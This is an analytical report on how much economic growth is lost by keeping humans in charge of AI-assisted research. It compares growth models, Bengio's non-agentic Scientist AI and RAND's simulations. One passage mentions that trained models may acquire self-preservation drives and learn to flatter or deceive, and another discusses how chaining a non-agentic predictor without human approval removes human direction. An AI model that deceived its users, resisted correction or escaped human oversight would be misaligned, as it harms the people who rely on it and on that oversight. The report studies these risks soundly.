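# The growth cost of keeping humans in charge of AI-assisted research

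## What is being compared, and how the loss can be measured

Research and development is the work of finding new ideas, and most economists regard it as the main source of long-run growth in living standards. AI systems have begun to take over parts of that work. Some proposals for making advanced AI safer would let these systems help human researchers but not run research by themselves. If research without humans would have been faster, such a rule creates an *acceleration penalty*, the progress or growth lost by keeping research under human direction when autonomous research was possible.

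Estimates of the penalty differ widely, and much of the disagreement comes from what each author compares with what.

### Three regimes

A company's search for a better battery electrolyte could involve AI in three ways. Under *assistive AI*, a chemist asks a model which of two hundred compounds look promising, then plans and runs the tests. The AI raises the chemist's output but cannot do the research alone. In *human-directed research*, AI agents may do nearly all the work, from searching the literature to controlling the laboratory robots, but the chemist chooses the question and approves the main steps. An *autonomous AI researcher* chooses electrolytes as a topic, runs the experiments, interprets the results, and starts the next project without waiting for approval.

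Economists have studied human-directed research with agents less than any other regime. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines AI agents as systems that pursue complex goals with significant autonomy, planning and executing multi-step tasks. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), economists have so far treated AI largely as a tool that firms add to production, while developers have turned increasingly to agents. Economists who model both tend to compare the extremes. For example, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, compares a world of assistive AI with a world of autonomous AI workers and researchers. A rule that allowed agents under human direction would fall between the two, at a point that depends on how much human time each approval takes. If each approval takes very little time, human direction becomes nominal, as when a manager signs off five hundred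 experimental plans a day.

"Human-directed" describes how work is organised, while "non-agentic" describes how an AI is designed. A non-agentic AI explains and predicts but has no goals of its own and does not act in the world, as in the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI". A company can put highly agentic systems under close human direction. It can also write a short program that queries a non-agentic model for the most informative experiment, sends the answer to a laboratory robot and feeds the result back to the model. No human approves anything in that loop, so the whole system does the job of an autonomous AI researcher even though the model has no goals. A safe design therefore does not guarantee human direction, and the growth cost depends mostly on how the work is organised.

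### The research equation

Most of the calculations of that cost start from semi-endogenous growth theory. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets it out in its simplest form. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once. Somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once, and a million workers can then use it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and the stock depends on how much effort goes into finding them. In symbols:

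growth rate of technology = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and R is the combined research effort of humans and AI, measured in equivalent human researchers. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below one, doubling research effort less than doubles the flow of ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Suppose technology grows at a constant rate. The level A keeps rising, which drags the right-hand side down, so research effort has to rise just fast enough to cancel the drag. That happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Rearranged:

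long-run growth of technology = r × growth of research effort, where r = λ/β

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes r, the *returns to research*, as the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

With r at 0.32 and effort growing 4% a year, technology grows 0.32 × 4 = 1.28% a year. Effort doubles about every 17 years and technology about every 54, so each doubling of technology requires a little over three doublings of effort.

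These are realistic numbers for the United States. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided productivity growth by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of highly educated workers. They found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth had if anything slowed. Productivity growth per effective researcher had fallen by a factor of 41, halving roughly every 13 years. They estimate β at 3.4 for the whole economy, which gives an r of about 0.29 when λ is one. Charles Jones uses a β of about 3, or an r of 0.33.

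Individual fields differ greatly from the average. For the density of computer chips, Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2, so r is about 5, even though each doubling of density now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. On one of their two measures for corn yields, β is 7.2 and r is about 0.14. Doubling cumulative effort would therefore multiply chip density by 32 but raise corn yields by only a tenth. The r for chips is probably too high, because some of the gains attributed to the industry's own researchers came from other fields. Authors who take r from semiconductors will estimate a different acceleration penalty from those who take it from the whole economy, even if they agree about AI.

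*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the main recent challenge to this picture. They traced the patents of all US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research had risen. A given percentage increase in a firm's research spending also brought a larger percentage increase in patents at the end of the period than at the start. Patents were about as strongly associated with productivity growth as before, but the growth that remained after accounting for patents had weakened. They concede that patents capture only some ideas, and the unpatented ones may be getting scarcer. But if they are right, something else held growth down while research effort rose, and economists who infer β from the gap between growth and research effort mistake its effect for a shortage of ideas. The true r would then be higher than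 a third, and holding research back would reduce growth by more.

### A one-off boost and a workforce that multiplies

Assistive AI multiplies the output of each human researcher. Suppose it doubles research effort overnight, and effort then keeps growing at 4% a year as before. With r = 0.32 and λ = 1, the equation gives the following path.

| Years after the doubling | Growth of technology per year | Level of technology, compared with no doubling |
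|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56% | the same |
| 10 | 1.93% | 10% higher |
| 20 | 1.65% | 15% higher |
| 50 | 1.37% | 22% higher |
| Long run | 1.28% | 25% higher |

Growth doubles at first. But the faster technology advances, the sooner researchers reach the harder ideas, and growth falls back to its original rate, though the gain in the level is permanent. Charles Jones makes the same point about schooling. He argues that if every researcher gets twenty years of education, they are all more productive than untrained workers by a constant amount, which cannot sustain growth.

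A level effect can be large. If AI agents did so much of the work that one human could direct a hundred times as many projects, technology would eventually be 4.4 times as advanced as otherwise, by the same arithmetic. The boost could also recur. Tools that raised each researcher's output by a further 2% every year would lift the growth of effort to about 6% and long-run growth to about 1.9%. Jones considers the corresponding case for education, in which the quality of researchers grows exponentially forever, and finds essentially no evidence for it. Software may be different, depending on whether the human part of the work eventually limits the gains.

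Autonomous AI researchers change the equation because their number does not depend on the number of humans. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work through a case in which machines can replace people in research but not in ordinary production. Better technology raises output, part of the output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. Research effort now grows as fast as output, which is to say at the growth rate of technology, g, plus that of the population, n. Putting this into the rule above gives g = r × (g + n), or

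g = r × n / (1 − r)

With human researchers alone, long-run growth would be r × n. If r is one third, automating research raises long-run growth from a third of population growth to half of it. If the population grows 1% a year, this is a modest gain, from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

However, the result is very sensitive to r. Trammell and Korinek also cite an estimate of three fifths, for which the formula gives growth of one and a half times population growth. The economists who made that estimate corrected for the fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded, a problem that a company able to run many copies of its best model does not have. As r approaches one, the growth rate rises without limit. Above one there is no steady rate, because each doubling comes sooner than the last. This is *explosive growth*, which in the model reaches infinity in finite time.

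It may also be more useful to measure the loss over the medium term than in the long run. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Even with a low r, an increase of that size could bring years of rapid progress before growth settled down.

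Human research may not keep up its old pace. Charles Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more schooling, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue forever. The 4% in the worked example is therefore reasonable for the past but optimistic as a forecast. If the baseline slows, a given penalty will look larger in proportion to it.

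### Substitutes and complements

Whether human work limits how much research can be done depends on how well AI can replace it. Two inputs are *substitutes* if plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other, as with two brands of flour. They are *complements* if each is of little use without the other, as with flour and an oven. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, the inputs are substitutes and more of the abundant one can keep output growing by itself, while if it is below one, they are complements and the scarce one limits output.

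When research draws equally on AI computation and human judgement, the effect of increasing computation a hundredfold while judgement stays the same depends on how easily one can replace the other. If the two are perfect substitutes, research output rises about fiftyfold. If their elasticity of substitution is one, output rises tenfold. If it is one half, output almost doubles, and no amount of additional computation could raise it past double.

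For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that machines and labour are still complements, or at best on the borderline between complements and substitutes. Within research, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are among the remaining tasks. The growth penalty for keeping humans in charge could therefore differ greatly between, say, software design and cancer treatment.

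A rule requiring human approval makes human judgement a legally required complement to AI, whether or not it was one before. The rule does little to slow growth where people were already the bottleneck because the work needs their judgement, their patients or their consent. But it creates a new bottleneck where AI could have replaced them, and the loss grows as the AI improves.

### Three measures of the penalty

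The simplest measure is the loss of output at a given date, such as how much smaller the economy is in 2045 or how many treatments doctors still lack then. This loss matters most to citizens, because a patient who needs a drug in 2040 gains nothing if growth recovers in 2060.

A lower growth rate is the natural measure for a treasury, because its debts and pension promises become easier to meet as the tax base expands. The loss compounds, so an economy that grows half a percentage point more slowly is about 10% smaller after twenty years and 22% smaller after fifty. Missing a one-off boost also leaves the economy smaller, but the percentage loss does not keep growing.

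Companies and militaries have reason to measure the loss in months of lead over a rival. A developer can lose its customers to a competitor whose model is slightly better, and a defence ministry compares its weapons with an adversary's rather than with the ones it might have had. How many months a given gap in technology represents depends on how fast the field is advancing. In the worked example, an economy that gets the doubling of effort is 15% ahead in technology after twenty years of one that forgoes it. At 1.28% a year, technology takes eleven years to grow that much. Chip density, in the decades when it grew 35% a year, took under five months. So in a fast field, a delay too short for citizens to notice can put a company a whole product behind.

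The effect on a country's lead also depends on whether its rivals adopt the same limit. If they all do and are slowed equally, no country loses any of its lead, though all of them lose output. A country that adopts the limit alone loses both lead and output, and it may care far more about the lost months of lead than about the lost growth.

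## A safer design: Bengio's non-agentic Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal has proposed Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would leave humans in charge of research. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect it to help human scientists make much faster progress. Those scientists would still be slower than an AI that ran research alone, and the size of the gap would depend mainly on how many hours of work on each project people must do themselves.

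### A system that only answers questions

The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that could explain a set of observations and gives each theory a probability. An *inference machine* then takes a question and a candidate answer, and uses the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is right. A chemist might ask whether an additive will stop a battery electrolyte from breaking down and get a probability of 70%, along with the theories behind it. When two theories fit the data about equally well, the system keeps both, and its answers stay uncertain until somebody finds evidence that favors one.

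Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and *affordances*, the actions open to a system. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they worry about. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities. It would also keep no memory between queries, which would make it hard for the system to follow a plan over time.

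They worry about existing models because of how developers train them. A model first learns to imitate human text, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which can teach it to flatter or deceive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a training method meant to avoid both problems. Before training, a program relabels most text as a record of what somebody claimed. "This drug cures migraine" becomes "the manufacturer wrote that this drug cures migraine". The model then has to explain why the manufacturer wrote it, perhaps because the drug works or because the company wants to sell it.

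The other change is that developers never reward the model for what happens after people use its answers, a property called *consequence invariance*. They would not, for instance, keep one version of a forecasting model over another because its forecasts had led to better outcomes. Under these conditions Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training goes wrong:

probability of a dangerous model ≤ C × R

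They group untrained models by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many safety judgements to be wrong in the same direction. In one illustration, serious harm requires a chatbot's safety monitor to make 10,000 such errors, 100 with each of 100 users. If 1% of models made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^(−20,000). They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful outcomes.

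If C and R are small, the proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on those two claims. Errors in a real neural network are unlikely to be independent, since one mistaken belief can spoil thousands of answers. The theorem does not assume independence, but without it the tiny number is no guide to the true R. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice. A search for dangerous models could refute the argument by finding many of them, but it could not prove the argument by finding none.

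### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop the system, with $40 million from philanthropists according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main result so far, the 2026 safety case, is theoretical. It lists requirements for relabelling text but has no finished algorithm for doing so, and Bengio and colleagues leave most of the empirical testing to future work. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing to train and evaluate core components at scale.

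Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes two kinds of experiment that LawZero plans. In one, it trains small models from scratch and compares them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. In the other, it adjusts existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. The second approach gives up the mathematical guarantees but could quickly show whether a model can become more honest without losing ability. None of the three papers on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 reports tests of a trained Scientist AI, so for now any estimate of its effect on the speed of research has to be based on its design.

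### One research cycle, with and without people

Suppose the chemist wants to know why an electrolyte breaks down. She has to pose the question, because the system has no preference for studying electrolytes over anything else. It can then generate competing hypotheses without her. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, describes a generator whose output is checked by a neutral estimator. The generator can make imaginative guesses as long as the estimator scores them.

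To *design* an experiment, the system looks for the test whose result would most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. If the cause is traces of water in one theory and heat in another, drying a sample while holding its temperature constant will help to tell them apart. Nobody could score every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a separate generator that produces informative experiments more often than uninformative ones. Scientist AI would also screen out dangerous or unethical proposals. The chemist checks and approves the plan.

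A system that cannot act stops at this point, so in the 2025 proposal humans run the experiment or simulate it. Other groups are trying to automate that step. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes early AI systems that design experiments, run them in autonomous laboratories, process the results and start again.

After the battery has completed its charge cycles, Scientist AI can *interpret* the measurements by recalculating the probability of each theory. The chemist still has to decide what counts as a measurement and notice that one of the cells leaked. *Choosing the next experiment* uses the same calculation as designing the first, so it requires almost no technical input from her. But Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding the system's outputs and new observations straight back into the next query can turn it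 into an agent. Having her decide whether to run another round therefore helps keep the arrangement non-agentic.

Suppose the cycle takes 40 hours of human work, and AI can do any part of it 36 times faster. If people keep four of those hours for posing the question, handling the equipment, checking and approving, the AI does the other 36 hours' worth in one hour, and the cycle takes five hours. With no people, it takes 1.1 hours. Charging and discharging the battery adds time in both cases, and neither people nor AI can shorten that time.

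| Unavoidable experiment time | People do all the work | People keep 4 hours | No people | Speed-up from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 5 hours | 1.1 hours | 4.5 times |
| 3 hours | 43 hours | 8 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.9 times |
| 30 hours | 70 hours | 35 hours | 31.1 hours | 1.1 times |

With 30 hours of experiment time, the acceleration penalty nearly vanishes, and it stays small however good the AI becomes. If the AI were 360 times faster than people, removing people from a cycle without experiment time would speed it up 37-fold, but removing them from a cycle with 30 hours of experiments would speed it up by only 13%. The gain can never exceed the human hours divided by the experiment hours, here 4/30.

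The 35-hour figure assumes that a chemist is on hand whenever an experiment ends. If she works nine to five on weekdays, a cycle that starts on Monday morning finishes on Tuesday evening, and the next can't start until Wednesday. The laboratory completes three cycles a week, while an autonomous one working through nights and weekends completes 5.4. Most of that gap is time spent waiting for the chemist, which shift work would eliminate.

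Human direction also limits how many projects a laboratory can run. At four hours a cycle, a chemist with a forty-hour week can direct ten cycles a week, where she could once do one. Beyond ten, extra robots and computers add nothing unless the laboratory also hires more chemists. Autonomous AI researchers would not face that limit, so a whole field could lose a great deal of research even though each project took only four hours longer. The four-hour figure is an assumption, and AI developers only began to measure the real human bottlenecks in their own laboratories in 2026.

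### Gwern's case that agents win

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not stay content with systems like this. He uses *tool AI* for a system that gives information to humans, who act on it, and *agent AI* for one that acts on its own. He expects agents to do better than tools both at getting things done and at learning.

His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however good the algorithm. As the AI improves, the gain from removing the supervisor grows, until removal is worthwhile even if the AI is worse in other respects.

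Without experiment time in the cycle, the gain from removing people rises from 4.5-fold to 37-fold as the AI improves, just as Gwern predicts. But in the 30-hour case, the same law limits the gain. The battery is the slow part, so a company that dismisses its chemist completes at most an eighth more cycles. Gwern's argument is strong for trading and for software that developers can test in seconds, but weak for research that has to wait on chemistry.

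Gwern adds that people can make the results worse as well as delay them. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. If the chemist introduces more errors than she catches in her four hours, the penalty is larger than the time she takes. Chess players learn who was right at the end of each game, but a chemist may not know for years. That makes it harder to show that she has become a liability, and she can more easily go on believing that she is useful.

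The other half of the argument concerns learning. An agent can always choose not to act, so Gwern reasons that it should at least match a tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps. It should do better than a tool when it can choose its own data. AlphaGo, the Go program, reached professional strength by studying human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself. In experimental science, a trial that adapts to its early results can often stop after a fraction of the observations a fixed trial needs.

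This could matter most in slow research, where the economic argument fails. Suppose an autonomous system chose better experiments and so needed only seven cycles, while the chemist and her AI needed ten. If each experiment took 30 hours, the autonomous system would finish in 218 hours and the chemist and her AI in 350, a much larger gap than human delay alone would produce.

Scientist AI should avoid much of that loss, because it is meant to pick informative experiments and the chemist can accept its choice. The loss returns when an experiment needs hundreds of small adjustments, since nobody can approve each one. The chemist could approve in advance a rule for making them, but she would then be directing the research more loosely.

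### Drexler and Tegmark on doing without agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that research can be automated and fast without a unified agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes research and development as a collection of fairly narrow technical tasks that separate AI services can take over one by one. As developers automate the tasks that make up AI research, AI improves faster, but the improvement is spread over many systems and no single agent sets out to make itself more capable. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarizes his conclusion as a prediction that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

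In the example, one service could propose theories, another could plan the test, a third could control the robot and a fourth could analyse the data. Linked together, they would do the 40 hours of work in 1.1 hours, as fast as an agent. Drexler is right that this speed does not require a unified agent. But the services can only work this fast if nobody has to approve each step, and without those approvals the chain as a whole is an autonomous AI researcher.

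A company could build such a chain around Scientist AI, but the published safety case covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agentic systems built on it to later work.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that tools under human control can deliver most of what people want from AI, though he is more concerned with benefits than with speed. Bengio and colleagues, who drew partly on his account of agency, similarly cite protein structure prediction as an advance that did not require an agent.

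The research equation, again with returns to research of 0.32, gives a rough test of whether tools capture "most" of the gain. If the number of cycles completed measures research effort, human-directed research in the 30-hour case eventually raises the level of technology by 25%, and autonomous research raises it by 30%, so tools capture more than four fifths of the gain. In the case without experiment time, human-directed research raises technology by 95% and autonomous research by 215%, so tools capture less than half. Both comparisons overstate the tools' share because they ignore the possibility that autonomous researchers multiply.

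So Tegmark is probably right about batteries and medicines but, on these figures, wrong about software. Software users might be content with technology nearly twice as advanced as it would have been without AI, but a software company would not be content if its rival worked 4.5 times as fast.

### Would it be fast enough, and soon enough?

Bengio and colleagues address the objection that nobody can calculate the ideal probabilities exactly. Their claims about accuracy hold only as data and computation grow without limit. A real system would have to approximate, so they propose that it use safety margins and give no answer when it is too uncertain. It could also answer hard questions by averaging over many possible explanations, though this takes more computation than a single guess.

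In the example, making Scientist AI slower lengthens the cycle less than making it more cautious. If it worked 12 times as fast as people instead of 36, the five-hour cycle would take seven hours. If it kept its full speed but declined work that takes people a further four hours, people would have to do that work, and the cycle would take 8.9 hours. LawZero's experiments would therefore be more informative about the growth cost if they measured how often the system declines to answer, as well as how quickly it runs.

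Wiblin cites critics who worry that Scientist AI will come too late, because the leading models improve so fast and cost so much to match. He reports that training a full-scale version would take billions of dollars. Bengio replies that the method can reuse today's neural networks and much of the same training data, and that the stakes justify trying even if success isn't guaranteed. He also thinks the system might reason better than current models in unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubts this, since companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio answers that fierce competition keeps them focused on small changes to their current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

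A delay of this kind could easily slow research more than human direction does. In the 30-hour case, a laboratory that worked without AI for a year while waiting for Scientist AI would complete half as many cycles that year as it would with AI under a chemist's direction. It would lose as many cycles in that year as it would by keeping the chemist in charge for four years.

Bengio has extended the design in response to the objection that customers want agents. He told Wiblin that developers could ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal while remaining safe, and build an agent that uses the answers to choose its actions. He believes the same kind of guarantee can cover this agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists such extensions as current research. If they succeed, a Scientist AI could run the battery test overnight and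 start the next one before the chemist arrived. She would then keep her four hours only if her employer or the law required it.

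## A direct estimate: RAND's comparison of assistive and autonomous AI

In October 2025 Sytsma published a study for the American research organisation RAND that directly estimates what an economy would forgo by keeping AI assistive. It compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In *Tool World*, all AI is assistive. In *Agent World*, AI systems also do research by themselves, fill ordinary jobs and multiply as computing power grows. Agent World's annual growth rate is 3.8 percentage points higher on average.

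That gap is large, but other forecasts differ by far more. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade that range from 0.1% to 30%. Sytsma chose the two economies to mark the limits of what might happen. A country that restricted only research would lose part of the difference between them, and how much depends on what the agents in the model are doing.

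### How the model works

Both economies produce output from capital, technology and labour. In Tool World,

output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. The economy invests between 20% and 30% of its output each year, and 5% of the capital wears out. The workforce follows projections for the US population, whose growth slows from 0.7% a year to 0.5%.

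In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce:

output = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ω × N))^0.65

N is the number of agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent can replace, which Sytsma varies between 1 and 10. The plus sign makes agents perfect substitutes for people, so no job has to wait for a human. If a country with 100 million workers added 100 million agents with an ω of one, its output would jump by 57%. Output would reach double its original level once the country had built enough machines and buildings for the larger workforce.

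The number of AI agents in the model depends on computing power. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on AI hardware, the price of which falls 15% a year, and each unit of hardware supports a certain number of agents. To represent AI that builds or improves more AI, the model increases the number of agents per unit as computing gets cheaper, starting at a takeoff date between 2026 and 2030. By 2045, a dollar buys 26 times as much computing as in 2025. In the strongest version of this feedback, each unit of computing also supports 26 times as many agents, so a dollar supports about 670 times as many. In the weakest version, a dollar supports about 36 times as many.

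Researchers make up 0.5% of the workforce at the start, and their share grows 1.8% a year. AI tools multiply each researcher's output by a fixed factor between 1.1 and 1.9. Sytsma bases this range on estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% in various occupations. In Agent World, total research effort is the number of human researchers plus the number of agents doing research, with each agent counting as 1 to 20 people.

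### What the simulations produced

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045, no AI = 1 | Mean GDP in 2045, Tool World = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 | – |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 | 3.55 |

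These figures come from the study's results table. Elsewhere, Sytsma describes Agent World in 2045 as "nearly four times larger", or about three times larger.

Even 3.55 overstates the ratio in a typical run. An economy that grows 5.8% a year for twenty years ends up 3.09 times its original size, and one that grows 2.0% ends up 1.49 times, so the first is only 2.1 times as large as the second. The mean ratio is higher because growth compounds, so a few simulations with very fast growth raise average GDP far more than they raise average growth.

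Suppose Agent World's GDP grows 4.4% a year in nine runs and 18.4% in a tenth run. Average growth is 5.8%. Agent World ends up about 1.6 times as large as Tool World in the nine slower runs and nearly 20 times as large in the fast one, so the mean ratio is 3.4. The fast run accounts for more than half of that mean. In some of the actual simulations, Agent World's GDP was several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. Among 1,000 runs, one in which it ended up 1,000 times as large would add a point to the mean ratio.

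The median is a better guide to the typical run. Median growth of 4.6% a year, against 2.0%, makes Agent World's economy about 65% larger in 2045. That is still a great deal to give up, but much less than if the economy were four times larger.

Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes these cases to inefficient agents and a shortage of computing power. The research equations probably contribute too, because they include the multiplier for AI tools only in Tool World. Human researchers in Agent World therefore work without AI tools, whereas a real economy would surely use both tools and agents.

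The gains also seem to depend on agents taking over research almost completely. When agents made up less than 25% of researchers, growth barely improved. When they made up at least 90%, Agent World's growth advantage in 2045 exceeded 30 percentage points. However, the study's summary puts this advantage at 25 points, and its introduction puts it at 15. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

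Part of this threshold comes from measuring agents as a share of all researchers. If agents are as productive as people and the number of human researchers stays the same, going from 10% agents to 50% multiplies research effort by 1.8. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by five, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. A steady increase in the number of agents would therefore look like a sudden takeoff on this scale. The runs with the most AI researchers also have the cheapest and most plentiful agents, which work in the rest of the economy too. So the threshold does not show that a country with agents in half its research posts would gain little by adding more.

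### How many agents a computer can run

Sytsma tested which assumptions best predicted the size of the gap. The strongest predictor was the number of agents each unit of computing can support, followed by the share of GDP spent on AI hardware and the productivity of AI researchers.

Sytsma measures computing in units of what a machine performing 10^15 operations a second does in a day, and assumes that one agent needs between 100 and 100,000 of these units. The benchmark is the human brain, which is estimated to perform about 10^15 operations a second too and is assumed to work 5.7 hours a day, averaged over the year. One unit could therefore support about four agents as efficient as the brain. Even at the low end of the assumed range, an agent needs about 400 times as much computing as a brain. If AI came anywhere near the brain's efficiency, the model would greatly understate Agent World's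 growth.

The spending assumption, by contrast, pushes the estimate up. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on all information-processing equipment at less than 2% of GDP. If the simulations cover the range from 0.3% to 10% evenly, the economy spends over 2% of GDP on AI hardware alone in more than four fifths of them. Sytsma compares the top of the range to a wartime mobilisation. The average of 3.8 points therefore depends on cautious assumptions about what computers can do and bold ones about how many of them people will buy.

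### AI workers and AI researchers

Agent World differs from Tool World in ordinary production as well as in research. A law that kept humans in charge of research but let AI agents keep accounts, drive lorries and run factories would therefore give up only some of Agent World's extra growth.

Trammell and Korinek analyse the two kinds of automation separately and find that automating production is the more reliable way to speed up growth. Once machines can do all the work people do, they can also build more machines, so the economy grows rapidly even if technology doesn't improve. If technology does improve, growth accelerates. In their illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

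A shortage of land and raw materials would slow this process but wouldn't stop it soon. Suppose technology improves 1% a year and the human workforce is constant. When capital earns a third of all income, the economy grows 1.5% a year in the long run. If machines replaced people and earned 95% of income, with natural resources earning the other 5%, the economy would grow 20% a year.

Automating research alone has a much smaller long-run effect. It adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, given the returns to research that Bloom and colleagues estimate and a workforce growing 0.6% a year, about the average in the RAND study. This long-run figure isn't directly comparable with the twenty years that Sytsma models, because a sudden, large increase in AI researchers could bring a period of rapid progress first. But if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate,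 automating research alone could account for only a small part of a permanent 3.8-point gap.

In the simulation runs where agents made up at least 90% of researchers, technology roughly quadrupled in twenty years, growing about 7% a year on average. Its growth rate in 2045 was 1.4 times the rate at the start. Neither figure is nearly large enough to explain a 30-point rise in GDP growth, so most of the rise in those runs probably came from the agents in ordinary jobs.

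Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think production will matter more in practice too. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that research takes much more than reasoning. A researcher must also act independently, work with images as well as text, and keep track of a project for a long time. An AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs, which are worth more in total. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports their estimate that research has contributed only about 20% of labour productivity growth. Growth theorists would attribute more of that growth to research, because much of the return on new machinery depends on new ideas to build into it.

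If Erdil and Barnett are right, a rule confined to research would reduce growth fairly little, since AI systems barred from running laboratories could still work everywhere else. But Trammell and Korinek point out that faster research would also bring forward the machines that automate production. If autonomous AI researchers could develop capable factory robots by 2035, and human-directed research would take until 2045, the rule would delay automated production by ten years, even though it applied only to research. The loss would be largest if a country adopted the rule before AI could do most physical work, and much smaller if it did so afterwards.

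The two kinds of automation also reinforce each other. Trammell and Korinek show that automating both can make growth explosive even if automating research alone would not. Full automation may not be necessary, since Tom Davidson and co-authors put one threshold at about 13% of tasks.

The full gap would be relevant to a much stricter rule that kept agents out of every job. If a country allowed only non-agentic AI, such as Bengio's, its policy would be closer to that rule than to a restriction on research.

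### The research equation

How much AI researchers could add by 2045 depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Here the RAND study is unclear. With the values that Sytsma uses, the printed equation is

yearly increase in A = λ × R × A^0.45

where R is research effort and λ is a constant that makes technology grow 0.9% in 2025. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of λ × R × A^(−0.55). In the notation introduced earlier, β is 0.55 and the returns to research, r, are about 1.8.

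But Sytsma says a positive exponent means that each new increment of technology takes more research than the last. That would require a minus sign in front of the 0.45, which would make β 1.45 and r about 0.7. Sytsma also says that with an exponent of zero the equation becomes Paul Romer's classic model, in which a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. That is true only if the left-hand side is the growth rate of A, in which case β is 0.45 and r is about 2.2.

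A footnote makes it possible to test the three versions. According to Sytsma, technology would grow 1.1% a year on average between 2025 and 2045 without AI. Research effort would grow about 2.4% a year, because the workforce and the share of researchers are both rising. The fourth column below gives the average growth each version produces from these figures. The last three columns show how far ahead technology would be in 2045 if research effort were 1.5, 10 or 100 times as large throughout.

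| Version | β | r | Average growth without AI | 1.5 times the effort | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.1% | 1.11 times | 3.6 times | 94 times |
| With a minus sign | 1.45 | 0.7 | 1.0% | 1.09 times | 2.3 times | 9.4 times |
| As a growth rate | 0.45 | 2.2 | 1.1% | 1.11 times | 3.9 times | 180 times |
| Bloom and colleagues | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.06 times | 1.6 times | 3.1 times |

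The footnote fits both the printed equation and the growth-rate version, and rules out the minus sign by only a tenth of a percentage point. This evidence is thin, especially since the same footnote describes growth as slowing over the period, which is impossible if growth starts at 0.9% and averages 1.1%. Still, the simulations most likely used an r of about 2.

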